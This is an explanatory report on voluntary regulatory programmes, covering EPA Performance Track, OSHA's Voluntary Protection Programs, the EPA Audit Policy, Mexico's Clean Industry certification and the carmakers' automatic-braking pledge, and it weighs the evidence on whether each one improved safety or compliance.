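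The EPA did learn something about management systems from the scheme, because members let officials see how theirs worked. Officials found, for instance, that systems without outside certification tended to deteriorate. Coglianese and Nash suggest that such access could help an agency write better rules.

### Why the EPA closed it

Criticism reached a wider public in 2008. NBC's evening news questioned whether members deserved their status, and in December the Philadelphia Inquirer called the program a charade in a front-page investigation. The paper quoted Lisa Jackson describing it as "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". Six days later, President-elect Obama announced that he would nominate her to run the EPA.

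Jackson announced the closure on 16 March 2009, and the scheme formally ended on 14 May. She said it came from "a different era" and that she was responding to requests from members of Congress and others. Coglianese and Nash think money and staff time probably mattered too. Officials in the EPA's regulatory offices had questioned the effort of writing special rules for so few plants, and the agency closed another prominent voluntary scheme, Climate Leaders, the following year.

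The EPA removed the markers in its enforcement database that had identified members for special treatment, and members lost their extra time to store waste. The agency also told members they did not have to file their reports for 2008. Those reports had been its main source of information on members' chosen goals, so it had no comparable record of whether members kept up their efforts after the rewards ended.

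At least 15 states were still running nearly identical schemes when Coglianese and Nash published their study. The federal workplace safety scheme on which the EPA had modelled Performance Track also continued. In *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, Coglianese and Nash report that the evidence on the workplace scheme reinforces their findings at the EPA.

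## Exemption from routine inspections: OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

The EPA modelled Performance Track partly on the Voluntary Protection Programs, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, has run since 1982. OSHA exempts workplaces from routine inspections if it judges that they protect their staff exceptionally well. The scheme had 122 member sites in 1993, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). By 2008 it had 2,174, with more than 885,000 workers in total, according to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). The members included chemical plants, naval shipyards, 157 postal facilities and seven of OSHA's own area offices.

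### How a workplace joins and stays in

An applicant must have run a safety management system for at least a year. Managers must commit to the system and involve employees in it, analyse and control the site's hazards, and train staff. OSHA turns away sites that are facing enforcement action or have wilfully broken safety rules in the past three years. The site's injury rate, meaning the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time employees, must be below its industry's average. Sites that fall short can enter a lower tier while they improve, but more than 90% of members are in the top tier, called Star.

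The injury test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a site compares its three-year rate with the highest of its industry's last three annual averages. If the industry's average fell from 5.0 to 4.6 and then 4.2, a site with a rate of 4.8 would pass, even though its rate was well above the latest average.

OSHA visits every site before admitting it, which the EPA did not do for Performance Track. Three to five officials typically spend about four days walking through the site, interviewing managers and workers, and recalculating the injury rate. The site then has 90 days to fix any hazards they find. Some of the reviewers are volunteers from other member sites, whose employers pay for their time. This saves OSHA money, but it also means members help judge each other. OSHA reviews Star sites again every three to five years, and members send it a self-evaluation every year.

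The exemption covers only programmed inspections, the ones OSHA plans in advance. An inspector will still come after a death, a serious accident or a worker's complaint.

### What the exemption is worth

In 2002, OSHA and its state counterparts carried out almost 96,000 inspections, or about one for every 73 American worksites. Some of these followed accidents or complaints, and the exemption doesn't cover such inspections. OSHA also aims its planned inspections at industries and sites with high injury rates, so a site that qualified for the programs often had little chance of one anyway. In exchange for the exemption, a member accepts a scheduled review by a team of officials every few years, so many members probably see more of OSHA than they would have as non-members.

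This suggests that other benefits attract firms. Managers who spoke to GAO in 2004 mentioned better relations with OSHA, an advantage over competitors and cheaper insurance. One food-processing plant reported that its workers' compensation premiums had fallen by more than $200,000.

The reviews also take up a lot of OSHA's time. In 2003 it hoped to expand the scheme from about 1,000 sites to 8,000. Reviewing 8,000 sites every four years would take 2,000 visits a year, and regional officials warned that they lacked the staff. OSHA replied that its voluntary programmes had not reduced enforcement, since the number of inspections had held steady or risen slightly.

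### The claim that members have half the injuries

OSHA's main evidence for the scheme is that members' injury rates are about half their industries' averages. It reported rates 54% below average in the early 2000s and 52% below in testimony to Congress in 2012.

A gap of this size could exist even if the program had no effect, because a low injury rate is a condition of entry. Suppose an industry has five workplaces, with injury rates of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. The average is 4, so the three workplaces below it qualify, and their own average is 2. OSHA could accurately report on the day they join that members' average injury rate is half the industry's.

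In 2009 GAO found that OSHA had never compared members' injuries with those of similar sites that stayed out, so OSHA could not separate the programme's effect from this selection effect. OSHA did look at injury rates in the years just before approval, but sites often start improving long before then in order to qualify. One paper-industry member told GAO that it had 12 to 14 injury accidents a year before it began working towards approval and five or fewer in each of the last three years. If the programme prompted that improvement, OSHA's figures would miss much of it. The Danish study of OHSAS 18001 had the same difficulty. OSHA could have reduced the problem by requiring several more years of injury records from applicants, but it did not.

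The injury figures also come from employers, who can lose membership if the numbers are too high. Some employees at member sites told GAO that managers used the scheme's injury requirement to pressure workers not to report injuries. GAO compared members' reported rates with those in OSHA's on-site reviews and found discrepancies at 35% of the sampled sites that had data. One site reported a rate of zero, but the reviewers found 1.7.

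Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) reported a similar problem. The Inspector General compared the rates held by OSHA's national office with those in on-site reviews of 63 members. At 38 (60%), the two figures differed by at least half. The auditors chose these sites by judgement rather than at random, so the percentage may not apply to the whole scheme. They also compared the national figures with the members' annual reports, from which OSHA had compiled them, and found differences of at least half at 31 of 69 sites. OSHA's record-keeping must therefore explain some of the errors. Such errors don't necessarily make members look safer, but they do make the 52% figure unreliable.

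OSHA commissioned the polling company Gallup to study the scheme's effect, and Gallup completed the study in 2005. It sent a questionnaire to all 834 members in the federally run part of the scheme. Only 34% completed it, and nobody checked the injury figures they gave. The study did not account for other influences on injuries, and two thirds of the report dealt with members' mentoring and outreach to other companies. GAO concluded that the findings could not show whether the scheme worked. OSHA officials acknowledged the study's limitations but planned no further evaluation, because they considered members' low injury rates the best measure of success.

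### Members that stayed after deaths and violations

OSHA's policy requires its regional offices to reconsider a site's membership after a death. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. When GAO examined the scheme's files on these sites, it found no record of what the regional staff responsible for the scheme had done in response. It had to reconstruct their decisions from interviews and inspection files:

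| OSHA's response | Sites |
|---|---|
| Allowed the site to stay until its next scheduled review | 17 |
| Placed the site on conditional status for a year | 5 |
| Site withdrew voluntarily | 5 |
| Still waiting for the inspectors' findings | 3 |

One of the 17 sites had three fatal accidents in about five years. Another kept its Star status after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death, as well as discrepancies in its injury records.

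Deaths at 30 of the program's well over a thousand sites do not show that members were unusually dangerous, and even a well-run site can have a fatal accident. The missing records are a more serious problem, because the national office could not know if anyone had considered whether these sites still deserved their exemption.

Regional offices did not always act on high injury rates either. In 2007, 12% of members had a three-year injury rate above their industry's average. One reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Another had been above its industry's average in each of the previous four years and was still a Star site.

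The 2013 audit found that 236 of 1,834 members, or 13%, had either high injury rates or serious violations. Of these, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average for at least the last two years. OSHA had cited the other 79 for serious violations after deaths, severe injuries, complaints or referrals, and 55 of them stayed in the scheme with no change in status.

OSHA's rules allowed much of this. The agency waited three years, or four for small employers, before acting on a high injury rate, and then gave the site two more years to bring the rate down. A site could therefore remain exempt for up to six years with an injury rate above its industry's average. OSHA didn't consistently follow even these rules. Of the 108 members with high rates over three years, 28 had no documented action or had not received the required improvement plan. After allowing for extra information from OSHA,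 the auditors also counted 127 members whose on-site re-evaluations were at least six months overdue.

In its *Response to OIG's Draft Audit Report No. 02-13-203-10-105* (2013), OSHA called the 13% figure misleading. It objected to the assumption that an above-average injury rate means a site is failing to protect its workers, and said that only 6% of members had high rates over three years. Injury rates can vary a lot from year to year, especially at small sites.

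Waiting for three years of data, as OSHA does, helps protect safe sites from being judged on one unlucky year. A site with 50 workers and an underlying injury rate of 2 per 100, in an industry that averages 4, would average one injury a year, and three would put it above the industry average. If injuries occur at random, the site's rate will exceed the industry's in about 8% of years but in only about 3% of three-year periods. A high three-year rate is therefore stronger evidence of a real problem, which weakens the case for allowing another two years of exemption while the site tries to improve.

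OSHA agreed to review the policy. It had already tightened its response to accidents with a May 2013 rule that makes a member's status inactive within ten days when a death or catastrophe triggers an inspection.

Deaths among contractors, who often do dangerous work at sites run by other companies, remained an issue. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information to Identify Participants* (2017) followed a hotline complaint that officials had not responded properly to a contract worker's death at a member site. The auditors examined 23 deaths and catastrophes involving contract workers between 2013 and 2016. According to Safety+Health's *VPP and contract workers*, they found several weaknesses in how OSHA recorded and reported such cases. OSHA said it would change some of its processes.

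### What ordinary inspections achieve

The harm done by a wrongly granted exemption depends on how much an inspection would have helped. Inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble, so comparing inspected workplaces with others doesn't show how much inspections help. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided this problem by studying inspections that a regulator had assigned at random. They found that injuries fell at the inspected workplaces relative to similar ones that the regulator had not selected.

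By contrast, extra random inspections achieved little in Gujarat, where the regulator severely punished only extreme polluters. Inspections are more effective when ordinary violations also have consequences.

Even if inspections prevent injuries, exempting a typical low-risk site probably adds few. Suppose an inspection cuts injuries by 10% for four years, and the exemption removes a 1-in-73 chance of an inspection each year. Without the exemption, about 4 in 73 members would be benefiting from a recent inspection in any given year, so the exemption would raise injuries across the scheme by only about 0.5%. The 10% and the four years are invented, and the calculation leaves out any care that employers take because an inspector might come.

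The exemption is likely to do more harm at a member site whose safety has deteriorated. OSHA uses injury rates to choose which sites to inspect, so a site with four times its industry's average rate might be high on the list if it were not exempt. The scheme therefore does most harm when OSHA is slow to remove such members. Completing more of the overdue reviews could protect workers better than raising the standard for new applicants, most of which are probably safe already.

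### Maine 200 and the employers with the most injuries

In the early 1990s, OSHA tried a different approach in a Maine pilot called Maine 200, which offered employers with many injuries a choice between working with OSHA and facing intensive inspection. OSHA later designed a national version, the Cooperative Compliance Program. It informed employers with the highest injury rates that they were on a primary inspection list but could make an inspection less likely by cooperating. Cooperating meant finding and correcting hazards, reducing injuries, setting up a safety programme, involving employees and sending OSHA injury data every year.

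The Voluntary Protection Programs offered relief from inspection to sites with few injuries, which have little to change and little reason to fear an inspector. Maine 200 offered it to employers near the top of an inspection list, which have more to fix and, because the threat of inspection is strong, a reason to fix it. In the earlier model, these employers have a high cost of change s but also a large reward B from escaping inspection. They could still comply only on paper, so OSHA would have to check whether they had removed the hazards.

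Some employers selected for having many injuries will have had an unusually bad year, and their injuries would probably fall the next year whatever OSHA did. To avoid crediting the scheme with that fall, evaluators would need to compare the selected employers with others that had equally bad records but received no offer.

A federal appeals court struck down the national version in 1999. In *Chamber of Commerce v. U.S. Department of Labor*, it held that OSHA should have created the program through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's objections before adopting it. The decision did not forbid the bargain itself, but it suggests that when an agency makes refusal burdensome enough, it may have to follow the same procedure as for a mandatory rule, and so lose the speed that makes voluntary schemes attractive.

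OSHA was also trying to make safety programmes compulsory at the time. In 1998 it drafted a rule that would have required most employers outside construction and agriculture to have one, but it withdrew the rule in 2002.

After the ruling, OSHA kept a milder version of the warning. It wrote to employers with some of the country's highest injury rates and suggested where they could get advice. Smaller employers could use a free consultation service run by the states, and OSHA officials told GAO that requests for it often rose noticeably after the letters went out. This is some evidence that a letter from the inspection agency gets employers' attention, though it doesn't prove that any of them removed a hazard.

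### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The scheme had nearly 1,900 member sites in early 2026, according to BIC Magazine's *The future of OSHA's cooperative programs*, a column supporting its expansion. A bill to make the scheme permanent and give it a set level of funding was then nearing a vote in the House of Representatives. The column described OSHA's leadership under the second Trump administration as favouring collaboration over confrontation.

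In June 2026, OSHA changed the scheme's core elements to match the seven in its Recommended Practices for workplace safety programmes. *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026), in Occupational Health & Safety, reports that the members' association supported the change. This may make the scheme easier for employers to understand, but it would not by itself supply the earlier injury records or the comparison group that OSHA lacked. The BIC Magazine column calls OSHA's cooperative programmes "proven to save lives", but members' low injury rates cannot support that claim.

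## Lower penalties and inspection holidays: EPA's Audit Policy and Mexico's Clean Industry program

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs reward workplaces that already have few injuries. The EPA's Audit Policy and Mexico's Clean Industry program, like Maine 200, offer incentives to companies with more to fix, including some that are breaking the law. Under the Audit Policy, a company that finds, reports and corrects a violation pays a lower penalty. Clean Industry temporarily exempts audited plants from inspections.

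### What the Audit Policy offers

The EPA adopted the policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. Civil penalties under American environmental law generally have two parts. One takes back the money a company saved by breaking the law, and the other, the gravity-based part, punishes the company according to how serious the violation was. In the revised policy, EPA (2000) offers to waive the whole gravity-based part for a company that meets nine conditions. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, sets them out:

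1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a systematic programme of self-checks.
2. No law, permit or settlement required the check that uncovered it.
3. The company reported it within 21 days of discovery (10 days under the original policy).
4. It did so before anyone announced an inspection or investigation or gave notice of a lawsuit.
5. It corrected the violation within 60 days, unless technical problems prevented this, and repaired any harm.
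6. It worked out why the violation happened and took steps to prevent another.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that site in the past three years, or at the parent company's other sites in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and did not breach an earlier order or settlement.
9. The company cooperates with the EPA and hands over the documents it asks for.

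A company that meets every condition except the first gets a 75% reduction. The EPA also generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that comes forward in good faith, provided the violation did no actual harm. But the policy is only a guideline, so a company that reports a violation has no enforceable right to the reduction.

The company still has to pay back what it saved. Without that rule, a factory could skip a year of required tests, confess and keep the money. The rule also makes confession more worthwhile for some violations than for others. Suppose a factory saved $10,000 by neglecting a filter, and the punitive part of the penalty would be $40,000. Confessing would cost it $10,000 and getting caught would cost $50,000, so confessing is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. If another factory saved $500 by failing to file a form and faced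 a punitive charge of $9,500, confessing would be cheaper once the chance of discovery passed 5%.

This may help explain what companies chose to disclose. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined the cases in the policy's docket from 1994 to 1999. According to Stafford, it found that more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping, and that the disclosed violations were very different from those regulators detected themselves. A missing report can matter, because inspectors use reports to decide where to look. Still, a large number of disclosures is poor evidence that companies have reduced pollution.

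Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and the EPA refused relief on grounds of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times, according to agency figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. Most of the disclosed violations may have been harmless, but the EPA may also have missed some that weren't. Its Inspector General found that the agency's online disclosure system lacked adequate controls to ensure that staff screened companies for eligibility and spotted signs of criminal conduct or imminent hazards, National Law Review reports. The EPA accepted the Inspector General's recommendations and proposed to carry them out by September 2023, according to the publication's *EPA Audit Policy Update*.

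Even a well-run discount could make companies less careful. Stafford describes a 1994 model by the economists Kaplow and Shavell in which the regulator avoids this by setting the reduced fine equal to what a company should expect to pay if it stays silent. If a silent company has a 10% chance of a $50,000 fine, the reduced fine would be $5,000. Companies then have the same reason to obey the law as before, and inspectors don't have to visit those that have confessed. In a later model by Innes, a fine below that level gets more damage repaired early, but companies may take less care to prevent it.

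### Whether companies that confessed kept their promises

Companies that use the policy set up internal compliance procedures and promise not to repeat the violation, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*. A company could easily make that promise without acting on it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tested when companies follow through, using data from 1993 to 2003 on hundreds of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They judged follow-through by whether a facility's compliance improved after it promised to police itself.

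Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the commitments under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

Surveillance helped and threats didn't, even though companies fear inspectors mainly because they can impose sanctions. Short and Toffel argue that self-regulation depends partly on a company's own sense that it ought to obey the law, which regulators can support or undermine. A manager who volunteers has some commitment to the procedures, and regular inspections keep them on the agenda, but one who signs because the EPA has threatened the company may think the agency wants only a signature.

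The result on threats may reflect which companies regulators choose to threaten. Regulators presumably threaten the companies they trust least, and those companies might have broken their promises anyway. Short and Toffel took past compliance into account, but officials may know things about a company that its record doesn't show. The surveillance result is harder to dismiss. Frequent inspections should uncover more violations and make a facility's record look worse, so if closely watched facilities still improved more, increased detection probably doesn't explain it. But those facilities may also be larger and have more environmental staff, which would make a promise easier to keep.

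### Whether they complied better and saw fewer inspectors

A companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), examined whether regulators can learn anything reliable about a company from its disclosure of violations. Toffel and Short found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these firms, and Toffel and Short conclude that the improvement justified the shift.

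In an earlier version of the study, a working paper of the same name, Toffel and Short (2008) measured performance by abnormal events that released toxic pollution, which are closer to an outcome measure than a count of legal violations is. These events became less frequent, on average, at facilities that had committed to self-policing, but there was strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean compliance records. Those facilities also received what Toffel and Short call an "inspection holiday", while regulators didn't significantly reduce their scrutiny of facilities with worse records. On this evidence, the policy mainly improved facilities that already performed well, and regulators could distinguish them from the rest.

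Stafford found a different pattern in hazardous waste regulation. Facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected afterwards, but the reduction was smaller for those with good records than for those with poor ones. This may be partly because facilities with poor records were more likely to be inspected to begin with. If disclosure cuts every facility's chance of inspection by a quarter, a 40% chance falls to 30%, while an 8% chance falls only to 6%. The two studies also cover different laws and officials. But if Stafford's pattern is more typical, the EPA was giving the most relief to companies that Short and Toffel found least likely to keep their promises.

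Stafford also raises the possibility that companies disclose strategically. Pfaff and Sanchirico had suggested that minor confessions could be "red herrings" that keep inspectors away from bigger problems. If a hypothetical plant has a hidden violation that would cost it $200,000 if found, and a 20% chance of an inspection that would find it, its expected loss is $40,000. If confessing to a missing form costs $500 and lowers the chance of an inspection to 15%, the expected loss falls by $10,000. Nobody has shown that companies commonly do this, and Toffel and Short's finding that disclosers improved suggests that most of them don't.

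Toffel and Short argue that a signal separates good companies from bad ones only if it is too hard for the bad ones to fake. By that standard, admitting to a violation should be more informative than joining most voluntary schemes. But admitting to late paperwork is easy, so the signal's value depends on what the company admits and whether it carries out the self-policing.

These studies compare facilities that chose to disclose with others, so a selection effect is possible. Earlier studies suggested that the Audit Policy did not improve compliance rates, according to an EPA summary of a research project on self-policing.

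### How a Mexican plant earns its inspection holiday

Mexico's environmental enforcement agency, PROFEPA, inspects plants to see whether they meet legal pollution limits and fines those that don't, with higher fines for repeat offenders. It chooses plants at random but gives riskier industries a higher chance of a visit, and it visits small plants less often. The Clean Industry program offers a way out of these inspections. Foster and Gutiérrez (2009), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, describe how it works:

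1. The plant signs up and pays for an audit by an independent firm on a list that PROFEPA maintains.
2. The auditor identifies what the plant must do to meet the legal limits.
3. The plant agrees a repair plan with PROFEPA and gets a grace period without inspections while it carries out the work.
4. Once the plant meets the standards, PROFEPA gives it a Clean Industry Certificate, which it can use in its marketing.
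5. The certificate exempts the plant from inspections for at least two more years.

Between 1997 and 2007, 2,568 plants received Mexico's Clean Industry certificate. The program requires compliance with existing law, whereas Performance Track required members to go beyond it. Even compliance would have been an improvement for most plants. In the inspection data that Foster and Gutiérrez used, between 79% and 84% of plants failed inspection before certification began, with little difference between heavily and lightly inspected industries.

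The plant pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. It must choose an auditor from PROFEPA's approved list, but it can still choose the most lenient one.

### Who joined, and whether they stayed clean

In *Voluntary environmental regulation in developing countries*, Blackman, Lahiri and colleagues (2010) used data on more than 100,000 Mexican facilities from the program's first decade and found that plants regulators had recently fined were more likely to join. In a working-paper version covering more than 60,000 facilities, Blackman and colleagues also found that plants were more likely to join if they were relatively large, sold their goods abroad or to the government, or used imported materials. Clean Industry seems to have attracted dirty plants, although critics often complain that voluntary schemes attract firms that are already clean.

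If those plants had cleaned up and stayed clean, regulators should have fined them less often afterwards. But Blackman and colleagues found that regulators did not fine graduates at a substantially lower rate than plants that had never joined. They conclude that the program had no large, lasting effect on environmental performance.

Fines are a rough measure of pollution, because a plant is fined only if it breaks the rules and an inspector notices. While their exemption lasted, graduates should have had fewer fines even if they had changed nothing. This makes the result look worse for the program, unless inspectors scrutinized graduates more than other plants once the exemption ended, which they might have done because many graduates were large. Graduates also had more recent fines than most plants when they joined, so matching the others could be an improvement. But some of that improvement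 would have happened anyway, because a plant that has an unusually bad year tends to do better the next.

In an earlier version of this research, from 2007, Blackman and his colleagues argued that if fined plants joined and then met the standards to graduate, the program was probably reducing pollution. Foster and Gutiérrez replied that the fine might already have made the plant comply. The plant could then have obtained a certificate at little extra cost, and the program would not have caused the repairs.

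### The certificate as information

Foster and Gutiérrez think certification may reduce pollution even if the certified plants would have complied without it, because it tells PROFEPA which plants it can stop inspecting. In their model, a plant picks the cheapest of three options:

- comply without a certificate, at a cost of C + d
- comply and get a certificate, at a cost of αC + βd
- break the rules, at an expected cost of P × M

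Every plant in an industry pays C to meet the limits, and d is the individual plant's extra cost, which the regulator can't see. P is the chance of an inspection and M is the fine. The constants α and β describe how certification changes C and d, through the price of the audit, the grace period and the benefits of the certificate. In the version that Foster and Gutiérrez think fits Mexico, certification lowers the shared cost (α is less than 1) but adds more for plants that find compliance difficult (β is greater than 1). The table uses invented numbers, with C = 10, α = 0.8, β = 1.5 and P × M = 16.

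| Plant's extra cost d | Comply without a certificate | Comply with a certificate | Break the rules | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 16 | Certificate |
| 5 | 15 | 15.5 | 16 | Comply without one |
| 8 | 18 | 20 | 16 | Break the rules |

The first plant gets a certificate, but it would have complied anyway at a cost of 12. So far the program has only produced a selection effect. Once the first plant identifies itself, PROFEPA can send inspectors to the other two, and the higher risk of a fine may make the third plant comply. A study that compared certified plants with uncertified ones in the same industry would then underestimate the program's effect, because the uncertified plants would have become cleaner too.

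PROFEPA had no cheap way to measure emissions at each plant, so Foster and Gutiérrez used satellite estimates of airborne particles in different areas. Concentrations were significantly lower in areas with certified plants and, as the model predicts, in areas with many uncertified plants from industries with high certification rates. This is suggestive, but satellite data can't be used to trace the particles to individual factories. Industries with many certificates may have been modernising for other reasons, such as foreign customers or newer equipment. The model also assumes that every certified plant complies, which is untrue if auditors are lenient.

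Investors seem to have treated certification as good news. In *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification* (2013), Foster and Gutiérrez report that share prices in a sample of publicly traded firms rose unexpectedly around certification announcements. Investors may have learned that a company was well run, or simply valued two years without inspections.

### Whether these schemes need an active regulator

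Much of this evidence suggests that voluntary disclosure and certification work only when companies expect inspectors to catch violations. EPA has promoted the Audit Policy on that basis, asking companies on its *Compliance Incentives* web page whether they believe it is "only a matter of time before a regulatory agency finds out". Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose violations. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, likewise found that facilities were more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or enforcement action.

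In Mexico, about 4% of plants in the least inspected industries obtained the Clean Industry certificate, compared with 10% in the most inspected ones. Blackman and Guerrero (2012) found in *What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico?* that fines also encouraged Mexican plants to seek ISO 14001 certification. The threat of penalties therefore increased demand for both the government's certificate and one from a private standards body.

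The best evidence on voluntary agreements under a weak regulator comes from Blackman and Sisto's study of four such agreements in Mexico. The government turned to them because gaps in the law, public institutions and physical infrastructure had made ordinary regulation ineffective, but the same gaps then undermined the agreements. Blackman and Sisto conclude that voluntary regulation is unlikely to fix a failing mandatory system in a developing country.

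Other explanations could account for some of these patterns. Inspectors concentrate on large, complicated and dirty plants, which have more violations to disclose and more staff to look for them. Industries with high certification rates also tend to export, and foreign buyers may want the certificate. Foster and Gutiérrez point to Mexican beer, a major export whose makers had one of the highest certification rates even though they were inspected only moderately often. Company-level research on the Audit Policy, published in 2006, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions increased its use.

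Most of the evidence also concerns who joins. A plant that joins because of a fine may do the minimum and relapse, which is one interpretation of what Blackman and colleagues found in Mexico. That interpretation would fit Short and Toffel's finding that promises made under an explicit threat were less likely to last. Of these studies, Short and Toffel's is the main evidence that an active regulator makes members change more after they join, but it covers only one law in one country. It supports the claim that inspections help, but doesn't show that the schemes achieve nothing without them.

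### Whether the reward weakens the threat

If companies join because they fear inspectors, rewarding them with fewer inspections could remove their reason to keep improving. In the earlier model, a firm does at least as well by making real changes as by complying on paper when p(B + F) is at least s. An exemption from inspection raises the reward B by lowering p, the chance of detection. Suppose B and F are 10, p is 0.5 and the cost of change s is 6. Then p(B + F) is 10, and the firm does better to make real changes. If an exemption raises B to 14 but cuts p to 0.2, p(B + F) falls to 4.8, and the firm does better to comply on paper.

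In 1986, before the EPA created the Audit Policy, a commenter asked it to take audits into account in its enforcement. The EPA replied that agreeing to forgo inspections was "fraught with legal and policy obstacles". The policy therefore reduces the penalty for a violation that the company has already admitted, and keeps full penalties for anything it conceals. Researchers later found a reduction in inspections, but it was informal, so an inspector who became suspicious could still visit. That may be why Toffel and Short saw disclosers improve even as enforcement against them declined.

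Clean Industry goes further by exempting a plant from inspections for years, relying on the judgment of an auditor the plant has paid. If the plant lets its equipment deteriorate, the regulator may not find out until the exemption ends. This could explain why graduates did little better than other plants in the long run, but it's also possible that the program never changed them much. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need pollution readings from the same plants before they joined, when they graduated and several years later. Foster and Gutiérrez note that such data are rarely available.

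The effect on the rest of an industry depends on what the regulator does with the inspections it saves. Suppose the industry in the table has 100 plants and PROFEPA makes 30 visits a year. Each plant has a 30% chance of a visit, and breaking the rules costs 16 on average. If 40 plants earn certificates and PROFEPA keeps making 30 visits, the other 60 each have a 50% chance, and the expected cost of breaking the rules rises to about 27. The plant with an extra cost of 8 would now comply. But if the government cuts the visits to nine to save money, the chance falls to 15% and the expected cost falls to 8. None of the three plants would then comply. Even the one that had wanted a certificate would break the rules, because its certificate costs 11.

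American companies may soon face a version of this problem. *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* (D'Angelo and Green, 2025) describes an EPA that prefers voluntary disclosure and help with compliance to an enforcement-driven approach. If inspections become rarer as a result, fewer companies will have a reason to disclose. The factory with the neglected filter, for example, would save money by disclosing if the chance of discovery were 25%, but not if it were 15%.

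## Product safety pledges: automatic braking, automated driving and window-blind cords

The EPA's Audit Policy and Mexico's Clean Industry program reward individual companies that come forward. In product safety, the government more often rewards a whole industry by putting off a mandatory rule while manufacturers deal with a hazard themselves. American regulators have taken this approach to automatic brakes, self-driving vehicles and window-blind cords. The results range from automatic braking, where 20 carmakers kept their promise in full, to blind cords, where children continued to die while the industry repeatedly revised its standard.

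### The automatic braking pledge

An automatic emergency braking system uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised that by 2022 they would fit these systems to nearly all the light vehicles they made for the American market. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

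A carmaker met the pledge when more than 95% of the vehicles it produced in a year had an automatic braking system that passed the institute's test. According to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles*, the system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two trials, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both.

The institute published a count every year, based on the companies' own production reports. Consumer Reports helped monitor progress, according to Cars.com's *IIHS, Consumer Reports*. The table draws on three of the institute's announcements: *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

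| Production year ending 31 August | Carmakers above 95% | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo finished first |
| 2020 | 10 | Five of the others were still below 50% |
| 2021 | 12 | Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Chrysler, was at 43% |
| 2022 | 15 | Stellantis passed 95% |
| 2023 | 20 | General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche rose sharply, and Kia closed a small gap |

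The public could see which companies were late. In December 2022, Claims Journal's *Fifteen Automakers Reach Automatic Braking Goals this Year* (2022) named the five that had not finished and gave their deadline, 31 August 2023. All five met it. The companies supplied the production figures, but they had little room to exaggerate, because a buyer can check whether a car has the system and the institute can test it.

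### How much the pledge added

The brakes clearly work. Jessica Cicchino of the institute reported in 2017 that cars with both automatic braking and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as the same models without them. When the carmakers signed, the institute estimated that the pledge would make the systems standard three years sooner than regulation could, preventing 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries in those three years. It later raised the estimate to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025.

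These estimates compare the pledge with a slow regulatory process, and the institute underestimated how much faster the pledge would be. The later federal rule set a deadline of 2029, six years after the last carmaker met the pledge.

But many cars would have had automatic braking without the pledge or a rule. The institute already counted crash prevention towards its safety awards, which carmakers like to advertise. The European Union was making automatic braking compulsory on new models from July 2022, and most of the 20 companies also sell cars there. Volvo and Mercedes-Benz probably needed no encouragement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of the cars built in 2023 would have had the system anyway. The pledge would then account for 15 of the 95 percentage points, and so for about a sixth of the crashes the system prevents in those cars. The real figure is hard to estimate because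 there was no comparable group of carmakers outside the pledge.

The slowest companies provide the best evidence that the programme had an effect. A general trend towards safer cars would not by itself have taken Stellantis from 43% to over 95% in one year, or caused sharp rises at four more companies just before the deadline. Scheduled redesigns may explain some of these jumps, but the likeliest reasons for several slow companies to speed up at once seem to be the deadline, public reporting of progress and the shrinking list of companies that had not finished.

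### The pledge's test and the federal rule

The pledge also helped delay regulation. Safety advocates petitioned NHTSA in January 2016 to make automatic braking mandatory, and a year later the agency denied the petition, partly because of the voluntary commitment. Congress overrode that decision in November 2021 by ordering a minimum performance standard. NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* sets out what it requires.

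| | 2016 pledge | 2024 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid a collision altogether at up to 62 mph |
| Higher speeds | No test | Brake automatically at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No test | Detect them in daylight and darkness, and brake at up to 45 mph |
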